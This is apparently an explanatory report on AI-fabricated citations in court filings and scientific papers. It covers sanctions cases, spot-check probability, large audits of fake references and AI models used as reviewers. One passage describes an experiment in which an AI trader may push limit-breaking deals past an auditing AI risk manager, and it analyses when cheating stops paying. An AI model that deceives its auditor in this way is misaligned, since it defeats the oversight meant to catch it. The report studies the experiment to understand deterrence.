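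The same is true of checking citations. If a $600 check can save a defendant at most $2,442, it breaks even only when about one filing in four contains an error that would decide the case. Plaintiffs with small claims therefore have little reason to fear a check, even from opponents who could afford one.

A defendant can still look up the cited cases for free, as the tenant did with the landlord's brief. Nobody seems to have counted how often people without lawyers catch or miss false citations by the other side's lawyer. The incentives suggest that lawyers take less care against such opponents, but there is no direct evidence that they do.

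### Shahid v. Esaam

The best-documented case of a judge signing an order based on invented law is a Georgia divorce. Sufyan Esaam filed for divorce in April 2022 and notified his wife, Nimat Shahid, by publication, a method for people whose whereabouts are unknown. The court granted the divorce in July. In October 2023 Shahid asked it to reopen the case. She said she had moved to Texas after they separated and that Esaam had not made a reasonable effort to find her.

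According to the Georgia Court of Appeals' decision in *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), Esaam's lawyer, Diana Lynch, responded with a filing that cited seven cases, none of which appear to exist. After a hearing, the judge refused to reopen the divorce. The judge's order relied on two of the seven cases. The appeals court noted that the order "purports to have been prepared by" Lynch, but made no finding about who had put the fake cases in it. Judges in many state courts commonly ask lawyers to draft their orders, according to The Volokh Conspiracy.

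Shahid pointed out the two fake cases when she applied for permission to appeal, and again in her brief. Lynch's reply did not address them. It cited 15 cases, of which seven were invented and four were irrelevant to the points they were cited for. One of the invented cases was cited to support a request for legal fees. The judges suspected that AI had written the reply but could not confirm it.

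On June 30, 2025, the appeals court cancelled the order refusing to reopen the divorce case, sent the case back for a new hearing and ordered Lynch to pay Shahid $2,500, the most its rules allow. The court did not overturn the divorce decree, although ABA Journal's *How do judges use generative AI* reports that it did.

The fake cases ended up helping Shahid. She had not provided a transcript of the hearing, and without one an appeal court normally presumes that the trial judge followed the law. The two fake cases were enough to overcome that presumption.

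Shahid took part in the dispute over reopening the case and had a lawyer on appeal. Only the original divorce appears to have gone ahead without her, and the appeal court reported no false citations in that decree. The case therefore shows that a judge can sign an order based on invented cases even when the other side is in court. Shahid got the order cancelled only because she could pursue an appeal and someone on her side had noticed that the cases did not exist.

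### Errors in orders that nobody appeals

Georgia has had at least two similar orders since. In *Henry County Schools v. Grant*, the plaintiffs' lawyer drafted an order that misquoted real cases, ignored binding Georgia precedent and relied on at least one invented case, and the trial judge signed it (Berman, 2026, *Trial Court's Order Contained Hallucinated Mistake*). In June 2026 the appeal court called the lawyer's conduct "troubling" and the judge's failure to notice any of the errors "regrettable". A month earlier, in *Payne v. State*, Georgia's Supreme Court sanctioned a lawyer who prepared an order citing invented cases, and urged trial judges to review such drafts carefully.

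A fake case can seem more credible once it appears in a court order. In *Torres Campos v. Munoz* (2026), the Californian dispute over a dog, Munoz's lawyer was her cousin, who worked for free and had no paid research subscription. One of the two fake cases came from an article on Reddit. According to the California Court of Appeal, the lawyer said she had assumed that the citations "had already been vetted" because they were in the court's official record.

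All of these orders came to light after someone appealed. No default judgment, eviction order or debt judgment based on a fake case seems to have surfaced, and there are two plausible reasons.

One reason an error in a default judgment may go unrecorded is that nobody is looking for it. For the judgment to enter Charlotin's database, the defendant would have to hear about it, obtain the plaintiff's filing, look up the cases cited there and go back to court, and a judge would then have to write about the error. Many defendants may never hear about the judgment. The National Center for State Courts cites a study of debt cases in Brooklyn and Queens in which only 6% of defendants received the court papers in person. Some people first learn that they have been sued when money is taken from their wages under a court order.

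The other possible reason is that such errors are rare. A debt claim rests mainly on a contract and account statements, and the plaintiff may not need to cite any cases. Fewer citations give a chatbot fewer chances to invent one.

The closest evidence on whether courts check unopposed claims comes from debt collection lawsuits. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Debt Collection Lawsuits Continue to Flood State and Local Courts* (2026) reports that fewer than 4% of people sued for debt have a lawyer. California, Connecticut and Minnesota have rules meant to ensure that courts examine the plaintiff's documents, but research in those states suggests that courts may not examine them thoroughly and may be granting judgments on claims without merit. This isn't direct evidence about false citations, but a court that doesn't thoroughly examine the documents it is supposed to check probably won't look up cases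 that nobody has questioned.

A single mistake could also spread widely. In the four states with data, one company, LVNV Funding, filed 23% of all debt lawsuits in 2025. If a company of that size put a false citation in its standard paperwork, the citation could appear in thousands of cases against people without lawyers. There is no sign that this has happened, but if it did, it could go unnoticed for a long time.

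### When the party without a lawyer files the errors

There is far more evidence about errors by self-represented litigants, because the other side usually has a lawyer who can find the errors. The other side then has to pay that lawyer, and often recovers little of the money.

Oscar Brownfield is suing an Oklahoma school district that removed him as a substitute teacher and wrestling coach. He says the district removed him illegally after he complained about discrimination against female athletes. Representing himself with help from AI, he asked the federal court to punish the district's lawyers for making false claims. Bloomberg Government's *Pro Se Workers' AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions* (2026) reports that his motion cited fictitious cases. The district's lawyers sought $7,000 for the time and resources they said they spent reviewing and answering it.

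In March 2026 a magistrate judge fined Brownfield $500 and warned him that the next penalty would be more severe. Even if the district received the whole fine, it would recover only about 7% of what its lawyers had asked for. Brownfield tried unsuccessfully to have the fine cancelled, arguing that courts should be more lenient with people who have no legal training. He had already spent $1,800 on a course about hallucinations and the ethical use of AI.

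In *Lothamer Tax Resolution v. Kimmel*, a federal case in Michigan, the penalty was larger, but none of it went to the opponent. Judge Hala Jarbou warned Paul Kimmel, who was defending himself, about false citations in August 2025. By November his newer filings cited dozens more fake or misrepresented cases, and she ordered him to explain. Kimmel denied using AI. He blamed editing errors and said some mistakes came from relying on summaries and search-engine pages instead of the opinions. His explanation also contained misleading citations. The Volokh Conspiracy's *$2900 in Sanctions for AI Hallucinations in Filings by Self-Represented Litigant* quotes her decision to fine him $100 for each of 29 false citations. She said she would double the rate if it happened again.

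Jarbou wrote that checking Kimmel's briefs "wastes the time of opposing counsel and the Court", but Kimmel had to pay the $2,900 to the court, so the fine did nothing to reduce his opponent's bill. The small firm in the landlord example would charge a guessed $100 or so for a 20-minute search for a missing case. At that rate, the fine would pay for a lawyer to look into about 29 suspicious citations.

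The opponent caught errors in an Arizona appeal over an inheritance. Jeffrey Kotchka, who had no lawyer, was contesting his mother's will and his sister Kim Dineen's appointment to manage the estate. His brief cited eight authorities, and six of the citations were faulty. Two were to cases that do not exist, and the other faults included wrong pages and false accounts of real cases. In their answer, Dineen's lawyers pointed out the problems, but Kotchka did not correct the brief or withdraw the appeal. He later admitted he had done nothing to verify what the AI gave him.

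In July 2026, in *Dineen/Shibata v. Kotchka*, the Arizona Court of Appeals struck out the appellant's faulty citations, which left his arguments without legal support, and ruled against him. It ordered him to pay the reasonable legal fees that Dineen had incurred because of the false citations, in an amount still to be set. She can also recover her court costs, but she will have to pay for the rest of her lawyers' work on an appeal that the court said "lacked merit".

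Some courts impose no penalty. In *Wilcox v. Gingrinch*, an Indiana couple suing a building contractor cited 14 fabricated cases on appeal. The Indiana Lawyer's *AI use by pro se litigants presents challenges for courts* reports that they lost the appeal in January 2026 and received only a warning.

These four cases show several ways an opponent can win and still pay for the checking, though they are too few to show how much opponents usually recover. The court may award a fraction of the cost, order the penalty paid to the court, or decide that a warning is enough. Even a full award would not help much if the litigant could not afford to pay it.

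### The defendants' complaint and the litigants' reply

Companies say AI has made lawsuits by people without lawyers more expensive to defend. In Bloomberg Government's *AI-Assisted Pro Se Litigation Requires Early In-House Scrutiny* (2026), Lee Barrett, an in-house lawyer at a mortgage company, writes that these litigants' filings increasingly look professional, so his side has to spend money checking whether the cited cases exist and support the claims. The company also has to pay someone to answer each new motion, which a litigant without a lawyer can file at little cost. Employers' lawyers told Bloomberg Government that the volume of AI-assisted filings makes cases last longer and cost more to settle.

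English lawyers have similar complaints. The owner of a family law firm told the Law Gazette that an opponent's list of ChatGPT citations was "all rubbish" and that going through it wasted a great deal of time. The side with a lawyer isn't always rich, and in family cases the cost of that time may fall on a parent who could barely afford a lawyer.

The number of these cases seems to be growing. A study covered in ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets* found that people without lawyers, not counting prisoners, brought 16.8% of federal civil cases in 2025, up from 11% five years earlier. The researchers attribute much of the rise to AI. But nobody in these accounts has measured how much defendants spend checking citations, as opposed to answering the extra lawsuits.

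Leitch (2025) argues in *The Inevitability of AI in Court* that self-represented litigants don't have the tools to verify what AI gives them. She wrote it for the National Self-Represented Litigants Project, a Canadian charity that she directs. Law firms and large organisations can use more accurate AI tools that individuals can't get. Where courts don't require everyone to disclose their use of AI, she writes, a law firm can use those tools without consequence, but a judge may refuse to read submissions from a person who admits to using ChatGPT.

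The Arizona judges acknowledged that people without lawyers often lack convenient access to legal databases and may have to visit a law library or pay for help. The Indiana judges made a similar point about Westlaw and Lexis, but neither court accepted limited access as an excuse.

For invented cases, the courts have the better argument. Kotchka could have looked up eight citations on a free website in a few minutes. Someone who can't find a case can also ask for help. One reader of Leitch's article wrote that he couldn't trace some citations from ChatGPT, so he asked a local law library. After about half an hour, the librarian reported that he couldn't find them either.

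Lack of access is a better excuse for misrepresented sources and unpublished rulings, which are harder to check without a subscription or legal training. Even then, a litigant can leave out any case they couldn't read, which may weaken their own argument but doesn't harm the other side. A tenant who receives a landlord's brief doesn't have that option, because the landlord's lawyer chose the citations. Lack of access is therefore a much more serious problem for someone checking another person's filing than for someone writing their own.

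### The judge as the last checker

If the opponent can't check a filing or never appears, only the judge is left to check it. Judges have the legal training and database access that the tenant lacks, but they are short of time. Marina Garcia Marmolejo, the Texas judge who asked opposing lawyers to flag fake cases, wrote that her court had "scant resources to spare" for finding them, according to Bloomberg Government.

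In Colorado's county courts, about 137,700 of the civil cases filed in the year to June 2026 had a lawyer on at least one side. If each case contained one filing with five case citations, looking up every citation at the small firm's speed would take about 5,700 hours a year, or the work of three full-time employees. Opening the opinions and judging whether they support the claims would bring the total to about 120,000 hours, or more than 60 employees. The real figures would be lower if most debt filings cite no cases. Courts could probably check whether the cited cases exist, but a full check of every filing looks unrealistic.

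Judges also have little reason to start with unopposed filings. The National Center for State Courts found that state courts have far too many civil cases to give each one individual attention. Judges concentrate on those in which aggressive parties keep filing motions and demanding decisions, which doesn't happen in a debt case where the defendant never responds. The center's *Early data signals increased civil filings, decreased clearance rates in 2025* reports that courts had more new civil cases that year and closed fewer relative to the number coming in, so the pressure on judges' time has probably grown since the earlier finding.

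Judges must also avoid taking sides. State rules of judicial ethics generally forbid them to help a self-represented litigant, or even to appear to. Federal courts have a similar limit. When a man challenged his state conviction without a lawyer, the Tenth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, said it reads such filings generously but "may not act as his advocate".

These limits probably don't prevent a judge from checking citations. The California appeal court in the dog case said courts as well as parties must verify that the citations in every order are genuine and support the claims attached to them. A judge who opens the cases a landlord cites is only finding out what the law is. Searching for better cases on the tenant's behalf, or suggesting a defence the tenant hadn't raised, would be harder to justify. So a judge can reject the landlord's fake case and still rule for the landlord,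 because the tenant didn't know which real case to cite.

Judges can be fooled as well. Michael Wilner, a retired federal magistrate judge overseeing part of a California case, at first believed the citations in a brief and almost put them into an order before noticing that he could not verify some of them. The law firms responsible had to pay $31,100, according to Ars Technica's *Judge admits nearly being persuaded by AI hallucinations in court filing* (2025). In TechSpot's *AI-generated legal filings are making a mess of the judicial system*, John Browning, a former appeal judge in Texas, says it is "frighteningly likely" that more of these mistakes will get through in busy courts. No count of orders containing such mistakes exists to test his prediction.

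Some errors also start with the judge. By the end of 2025, two federal judges had published faulty rulings that drew criticism from Senate Judiciary Committee chair Chuck Grassley. The ABA Journal describes misstated case outcomes and made-up quotations in judges' rulings, and reports that five judges and a computer science professor have written guidelines for judges who use AI. If a ruling like that goes against a tenant without a lawyer, the tenant has to find the error in the judge's citations before the deadline to appeal, using the same free websites as before.

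## Audits and peer review where there is no opponent

Unlike a lawsuit, a scientific paper or a consultant's report usually has no opposing party. The author wants people to accept it, and nobody in particular loses if one of its references is false. Editors, reviewers, moderators and curious readers have to do the checking, and they seldom have time to look up every reference.

### What a partial check can find

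Suppose a paper has 40 references, two of them fabricated, and a reviewer looks up five at random. The chance of missing the first fake is 35/40, and the chance of then missing the second is 34/39. The chance of missing both is the product, 76%, so the reviewer finds at least one fake only 24% of the time. Looking up 20 references raises that to 76%.

For a paper with N references, of which k are fabricated, a reviewer who checks n of them at random will find at least one fake with probability

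**1 − C(N − k, n) / C(N, n)**

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible samples that contain only genuine references. The formula assumes that the reviewer recognises every fake in the sample, so the real chances are a little lower.

| References checked (of 40) | One fake | Two fakes | Ten fakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13% | 24% | 78% |
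| 10 | 25% | 44% | 96% |
| 20 | 50% | 76% | over 99% |
| 31 | 78% | 95% | 100% |

Spot checks work well when a paper has many fake references, but badly when it has only one or two. If two of a paper's 40 references are fake, a reviewer has to look up 31 references for a 95% chance of finding at least one fake. At a guessed two minutes each, that takes about an hour, and it only shows whether the sources exist. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) reports that reviewers for computational linguistics conferences averaged 3.2 papers each in the May 2025 round. Checking 31 references in each paper would add more than three hours to unpaid work with a tight deadline.

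Spot checks look better if the aim is to find as many affected papers as possible. Suppose eight papers each contain two fake references, and the reviewer has time for 40 lookups. Checking all 40 references in one paper exposes only that paper. Checking five references in each of the eight exposes 1.9 papers on average, and the reviewer can then check the rest of the references in those papers. On average, about six affected papers still go undetected.

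### Audits with a fixed rate and budget

*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, an April 2026 paper on AI agents that audit each other, describes an experiment in which an AI trader proposes a deal and attaches four claims about it, for example that the risk is within an agreed limit. An AI risk manager audits the proposal with probability q and checks B of the four claims at random. The trader gains V if a deal that breaks the limits gets through, and loses L if an audit exposes it. Ignoring the small cost of writing the claims, the trader no longer gains on average by cheating once the chance of detection reaches V/(V + L), which is one in three if V is 1 and L is 2.

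The chance of catching fake references in a paper is the chance that the paper is audited multiplied by the chance that the references checked include a fake. If a journal audited 10% of its papers and looked up five of the 40 references in each, it would catch an author with two fakes 2.4% of the time. To deter that author, the penalty would have to be about 41 times the gain from the fakes.

Checking only a few references per paper can still deter carelessness with fewer lookups. Suppose authors take care when they face an 8% chance of getting caught, the figure from the earlier court example. The journal could create that chance by checking every reference in 8% of papers, which takes 3.2 lookups per submitted paper, or five references in 34% of papers, which takes 1.7. The smaller sample works only if a single fake is enough to bring the full penalty.

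The experiment is weak evidence that spot checks deter anyone. When the risk manager audited 30% of proposals, 0.6% of the deals it approved broke the limits if it checked one claim per audit, compared with 1.0% if it checked all four. The researchers attribute these low rates to deterrence. But the rate was also below 1% when the risk manager never audited anything, so something other than the threat of an audit must have kept most bad deals out. With audits in 30% of rounds, the chance of detection was also below the one in three needed to make cheating unprofitable.

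### An audit of 111 million references

The estimate of 146,932 non-existent references in 2025 comes from an audit that Yin and five colleagues published in May 2026. They examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN and PubMed Central. The first three hold preprints, which authors post before peer review. arXiv mainly covers physics, mathematics and computer science, bioRxiv covers biology, and SSRN covers the social sciences and law. PubMed Central is an American archive of biomedical journal articles.

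The researchers' program searched for each title in an index built from two large databases of scholarly papers and found 95.1%. A language model then removed websites and other non-academic sources, and the program retried titles it had misread. That left 1.54% of the references, which the program looked for in Google Scholar. It counted any it still could not find as unmatched.

Many unmatched references are real works that the databases lack or that the software garbled. To estimate how many were invented, the researchers used the years before chatbots as a baseline. The unmatched share stayed roughly level from 2020 to late 2022, then climbed, most steeply from mid-2024. They treated the earlier level as ordinary error and counted only the excess. For example, if 10 in every 1,000 references had no match in 2021 and 14 had none in 2025, they would attribute four to AI but could not identify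 which four.

| Collection | References examined | Estimated fabricated share, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 19.2 million | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The data end in August 2025, so the total for the year assumes the trend continued until December. Almost two-thirds of the August total comes from PubMed Central, where the researchers examined a random tenth of recent papers.

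The baseline protects the estimate from the kind of mistake that led İlter to withdraw the 17% figure. A program that misreads PDFs should misread those from 2021 about as often as those from 2025, so the errors cancel out. But the method assumes that nothing else made references harder to match after 2022. Within arXiv, fields whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing also had more fabricated references. This supports the researchers' explanation, though the correlation is moderate (r = 0.44).

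Yin's team considers the total a lower bound because the program checks only titles. It misses citations that give a real title with invented authors, and citations of real papers for claims they don't contain.

Fake references are also spread thinly across papers, so a spot check can easily miss them. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references have no match rose by 3.6 percentage points over the period, while the share in which at least half have no match rose by only 0.1 points. Authors probably take a mixture of real and invented references from a chatbot and look up only some of them. Papers by one person or a small team had higher rates of unmatched references, perhaps because fewer people read the draft.

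### What moderation and peer review let through

Volunteer moderators, helped by software, screen papers before they appear on arXiv. Yin and colleagues obtained 30,981 manuscripts that the moderators had rejected. By August 2025, 2.2% of the references in these manuscripts were fabricated, 4.5 times the rate in accepted papers. The researchers estimate that 78.8% of fabricated references still got through, because moderators accept far more papers than they reject. Moderation therefore stopped about 21% of fabricated references (its recall), although the moderators were not looking for them and presumably rejected most of these manuscripts for other faults.

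Peer review appears to miss most fabricated references, even though reviewers read a paper closely and know its field. The researchers took 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references and checked their published versions in PubMed Central. They estimate that 85.3% of the fabricated references were still there.

Journals may catch somewhat more than the remaining 14.7%. The test covers only preprints that journals later published, so it leaves out any that reviewers rejected because of their references. But some authors may have found and removed the fakes themselves. The two leakage rates also come from different collections, so multiplying them would not show what share of fakes survives both moderation and peer review.

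A journal's prestige offers limited protection against fabricated references. The most influential tenth of biomedical journals had clearly fewer of them and the least influential tenth had clearly more, but in between, the rate did not fall steadily as influence rose.

Some evidence suggests that reviewers filter out affected papers. Sakai and colleagues checked manuscripts under review that their authors had agreed to make public. In the May 2025 round, 24.3% contained at least one reference that the researchers' program could not match, compared with 18.8% of the papers later accepted at EMNLP, the conference linked to that round. But most of these unmatched references were probably false alarms, and authors had made only about a sixth of the submissions public. Badalova and Mayr mention stronger evidence from 2026, when the organisers of ACL, another large conference, checked the final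 versions of papers that reviewers had already accepted and found citations to non-existent work in more than 100 of them.

Papers with many fakes sometimes get through too. In July 2026, PNAS, a leading American journal, retracted a commentary on the ageing brain that it had published nine months earlier. According to *谁的锅？* (李 and 梅, 2026), the commentary's authors had asked Microsoft's Copilot to turn a list of PubMed numbers into formatted references and never checked the result. Most of the dozen or so references do not appear in public databases. If more than half were fake, looking up three at random would have had a greater than 87% chance of exposing at least one. Probably no one at the journal did this before publication.

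### Why the counts differ

Maxim Topaz, a health data researcher at Columbia University, once used a chatbot to polish a commentary. He told 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, that he checked all the references afterwards but missed a fake one, which a journal editor questioned. This led him to audit the biomedical literature, and he and four colleagues published the results in The Lancet in May 2026.

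Their program went through almost 2.5 million papers in the open-access part of PubMed Central, dated January 2023 to February 2026. It could check only references with an identifier, such as a DOI, which made up 97.1 million of the roughly 126 million references. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*, the program fetched the record for each identifier and compared it with the reference. If the two disagreed, and the reference survived several filters against false alarms, the program searched four databases, including Google Scholar. It counted a reference as fabricated only if none of the four databases had it.

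The program found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that one paper in 2,828 was affected in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in January and February 2026. Of the affected papers, 91% had only one or two fakes. At the latest rate, an editor who checked every reference in 100 random papers would have only a 30% chance of finding an affected one.

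Sakai and colleagues found much higher rates in computational linguistics. They took all 17,842 papers from three conference series in 2024 and 2025 and used a program to look up the titles of cited works in the field's own archive or on arXiv. The program could not match 4,104 references in 2,950 papers, so they checked those papers by hand. Twenty papers from 2024 and 275 from 2025 contained a fake reference.

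*Testing Our Foundations* (2026) covers a smaller field, computing education. Its researchers checked 464 suspicious references by hand and confirmed 30 as fabricated, in 14 papers. At SIGCSE, the field's main conference, the number of fabricated references rose from three in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

| Audit | What counts as fabricated | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yin | Title not found, beyond the rate before chatbots | 0.21% to 1.91% of references, August 2025 |
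| The Lancet | Reference disagrees with its identifier and is in none of four databases | One paper in 277, early 2026 |
| Sakai and colleagues | No such work, or at least two key details wrong | One paper in 39, 2025 |
| *Testing Our Foundations* | Details that a person could confirm as invented | 30 references in 14 papers |

Some of the difference arises because one audit counted papers and another counted references. A paper with 40 references is far more likely to contain a fake one than any single reference is to be fake. The audits also covered different fields, and computer scientists and social scientists seem to use chatbots for writing more than biologists do.

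Whether a reference counts as fabricated also depends on the definition used. One reference in the computing education audit has a real title and the right conference, but every author it lists is wrong and no paper in the proceedings starts on the page it gives. Sakai's team would count it as fabricated, while Yin's program would accept it because the title exists.

The most puzzling gap is between the two audits of PubMed Central. The Lancet study found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers by the end of 2025. Its papers had about 39 checkable references each, so about one reference in 7,700 was fabricated. Yin and colleagues estimated one in 370 for August 2025, roughly 20 times the rate.

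Much of this gap probably comes from references without identifiers. An invented paper has no DOI of its own, so the Lancet study could find it only if the reference included one anyway. Fakes are therefore likely to be concentrated among the roughly 28 million references that the program skipped. The program also discarded doubtful cases to avoid false alarms, and its precision was 91%. Practical Neurology notes that the researchers did not estimate recall, so nobody knows how many fakes the program missed among the references it checked. Yin's method includes references without identifiers, but it might also count real works as fake if they became harder to match after 2022.

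The Lancet figure is therefore best read as a minimum, and the true rate in biomedicine could be many times higher. The trend is more certain than the rate itself, since both audits found the sharpest rise from mid-2024. That timing is consistent with the 100 to 200 days biomedical papers typically take from submission to publication.

Because of that delay, the audits also provide little evidence about the newest AI models. Owen Queen of Stanford University and a colleague tested 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026 for known weaknesses. Губайловский reports in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* that the latest ones almost never invented references. If authors switch to these models, the rate of fake references in new papers should fall, but those already in print will remain unless somebody removes them.

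### Errors that outsiders found

Some of the best-known cases came to light because a reader happened to recognise something wrong. In 2025 Deloitte refunded part of its fee for a report on an Australian system for penalising welfare recipients. The report credited a University of Sydney law professor with a book that does not exist, and attributed invented words to a court judgment. The government had paid for the report and published it without noticing the errors. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the same university, saw the book's title, knew it did not fit the professor's work, and alerted the media.

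In May 2025 the news site NOTUS checked the references in the *Make America Healthy Again* report on children's health, which the Trump administration had released a week earlier, and found seven sources that did not appear to exist. Katherine Keyes, an epidemiologist, said she had not written a study listed under her name. The White House blamed formatting problems, and the government published a corrected version. The report had more than 500 references, so a random check of 20 would have included at least one of the seven only about a quarter of the time.

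Rudge did much better than a random check because he knew the supposed author's work. The reporters had reason to spend hours checking a government report on a controversial subject. An ordinary paper seldom gets that much scrutiny.

Outsiders are also more likely to notice a fabricated reference that names somebody well known. Yin and colleagues found that when the names in a fabricated arXiv reference match real researchers, those researchers have 68.8% more publications than the people named in comparable genuine references. A prominent scientist may well spot an unfamiliar paper under their own name. But the names in fabricated references are also less likely to match anyone real, and when none do, there is no real researcher to disown the paper.

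In November 2025, a pharmaceutical journal owned by Springer Nature published a paper criticising PubPeer, a website where readers comment on published research, for encouraging excessive suspicion. PubPeer's users soon identified five references that did not seem to exist. One reference in the paper credited a co-founder of Retraction Watch, a website that tracks withdrawn papers, with a Nature article that does not exist. Retraction Watch's *A year later, Springer Nature journal hasn’t updated article with fake reference* (2026) reports that the journal had still not updated the paper in November 2026.

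An error that is found may still go uncorrected. In court, a judge has to address an objection to a fake case, but a reader who reports a fake reference depends on the editor choosing to act. When Topaz and his colleagues carried out their audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers, according to the University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references*. Most of those publishers may not have known about the errors. Either way, authors had little reason to fear a penalty for citing an invented paper, so spot checks lacked most of the deterrent effect that makes them worthwhile.

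### Fake references in citation indexes

A false reference that stays in print can make later checks harder. Google Scholar has entries for works found only in other papers' reference lists, so an invented paper can get an entry. Yin and colleagues found that such entries, with no real publication behind them, have multiplied since 2024 in all four collections.

Sakai and colleagues traced one fabricated reference, to a 2024 paper on "distraction-based attack prompts" by Wei Chen, Arjun Kumar and Lin Yang, supposedly from the ACL conference. Google Scholar lists the paper and at least two later papers cite it, but the conference never published it. An author who looked up the reference in Google Scholar before copying it would have found an apparent match. The researchers therefore warn that a fabricated reference does not prove that the person citing it used AI.

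Smaller mistakes spread in the same way. Google Scholar and another index, Semantic Scholar, both left the first author off a report on AI safety by OpenAI researchers, and hundreds of later papers repeated faulty details from entries for that report. The consequences could be more serious in medicine, where doctors use systematic reviews to decide on treatments. The University of Eastern Finland says that other articles, including systematic reviews, have already cited some of the fabricated references.

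Automated checkers can also be misled into accepting fake references. Yin's program accepted a reference if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited the same title, so a fake that enough authors had copied would count as real. The Lancet study cleared any reference it found in any of four databases, including Google Scholar. Both methods could miss a growing share of fakes as they spread, and the measured rate could then level off while the true rate kept rising.

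A checker can avoid this by looking for the work itself instead of a record of it. In the ACL example, the checker would open the 2024 proceedings, which are free online, and find that the paper is not there. This takes a few more minutes, and a checker who has just seen the title in Google Scholar has little reason to do it.

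## Using a second AI model as the checker

Anyone can check whether a paper exists by looking it up in the conference proceedings. But checking whether its proof is sound, its calculations are right, or its evidence supports its conclusion requires someone with the time and expertise to follow the reasoning. Giving the document to a second AI model and asking it to look for mistakes takes less of both.

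### What AI reviewers find in scientific papers

In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) built a reviewer of this kind from OpenAI's GPT-5. One copy of the model reads a paper and lists objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, miscalculations and contradictions. Another copy rechecks each item, removes false alarms and marks the mistakes that could affect the paper's results. They ran it on 2,500 papers from two leading machine learning conferences and a journal, for less than $0.50 per paper.

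The reviewer reported at least one mistake in 99.2% of papers, and an average of 4.7 per paper. Most were minor. A robotics paper, for example, gave the number of optimisation steps as 500 in the text and 1,000 in a table. A few were serious. In a paper on optimal control, an invalid step undermined three of the four main theoretical results.

To measure precision, the researchers checked all 316 warnings for 60 papers by hand and confirmed 263 (83.2%). They chose only papers with at least one warning about a potentially serious mistake, so precision could differ for other papers. Some false alarms came from misread PDFs. In one paper, the conversion dropped a square root sign, and the reviewer reported the formula as wrong.

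Recall was lower, with the reviewer finding 60% of the 90 errors that the researchers planted in copies of five of their own papers. If both rates held for all 2,500 papers, the average paper would contain about 6.5 mistakes, and the reviewer would find about four.

Models find far fewer errors when the easy ones are removed. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 rewrite passages of recent machine learning papers so that one of each paper's main claims no longer held. They discarded an error if the model that planted it could find it again, which left 713 papers with one planted error each. Five models then read the PDFs and listed up to ten suspicious passages in each, most important first.

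| Model | Error in the first passage listed | In the first three | In the first ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9.0% | 19.2% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 5.9% | 16.3% | 35.2% |
| Grok 4 | 8.8% | 16.3% | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 12.6% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.6% | 15.7% | 19.8% |

GPT-5 listed about 8.5 passages per paper, so a person would have to examine about 22 passages for every planted error it found. Some of the other passages may contain mistakes by the original authors, which the test did not count.

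The errors Bianchi and colleagues planted included typos in formulas and simple miscalculations, which probably explains much of the gap between 60% and 39%. A careful producer will have fixed such mistakes, so 39% may be a better guide to what a reviewer of this generation would find in carefully prepared work.

### Finding errors and confirming them

All five models now have successors, and newer systems also organise the work differently. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes OSVerify, a proof checker from Liu's team. One agent breaks a proof into pieces and lists as many possible errors as it can. Another examines each possible error separately and classifies it as not real, minor or substantial. The design relies on the finding that language models often cannot find a mistake in an argument but can correct it once told where it is.

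Liu deliberately uses a weak model, gpt-oss-120b, to compare this design with simpler ones. The table shows the share of wrong proofs each method rejected while rejecting at most 5% of correct ones.

| Method | Putnam competition problems | Hard2Verify benchmark | First Proof research problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict from the model | 0% | 54.4% | 0% |
| Vote among 16 verdicts | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
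| OSVerify | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |

The zeros mean that a single verdict could meet the 5% limit only by passing every proof. Voting helped, but splitting the work between two agents helped more.

With stronger models, OSVerify found a mistake in each of 11 preprints that OpenAI had released after an internal review. Experts confirmed the mistakes, though the papers' main conclusions still held. Liu and two colleagues also used OSVerify on an early draft of their AI-assisted proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for more than 55 years. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had checked the draft in 12 separate rounds and found no errors. OSVerify, running on the older GPT-5.6 Sol, found an error that affected three places.

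Liu chose these examples and probably would not have included a proof in which OSVerify missed an error. Even so, the 12 failed rounds more likely reflect a blind spot the models shared than bad luck. If each round had had an independent 50% chance of finding the error, the chance of missing it in all 12 would have been one in 4,096.

### Correlated errors

Suppose two checkers each miss 20% of errors. If their misses are independent, both miss 20% of 20%, or 4%. But an error that is hard for one checker is often hard for the other too. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use an exact formula for the share that both miss:

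**p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))**

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of errors that each checker misses, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. If the misses are independent, ρ is 0. If the two checkers miss equally many errors, ρ is 1 when they miss exactly the same ones. With a correlation of 0.5, the share of errors that both checkers above miss is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12, or 12%. Out of 1,000 errors, the second checker would cut the number missed from 200 to 120, compared with 40 if the misses were independent.

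Different companies' models tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models' answers to the same multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choices among the three wrong options would match a third of the time. In a larger set of 349 models, the wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance.

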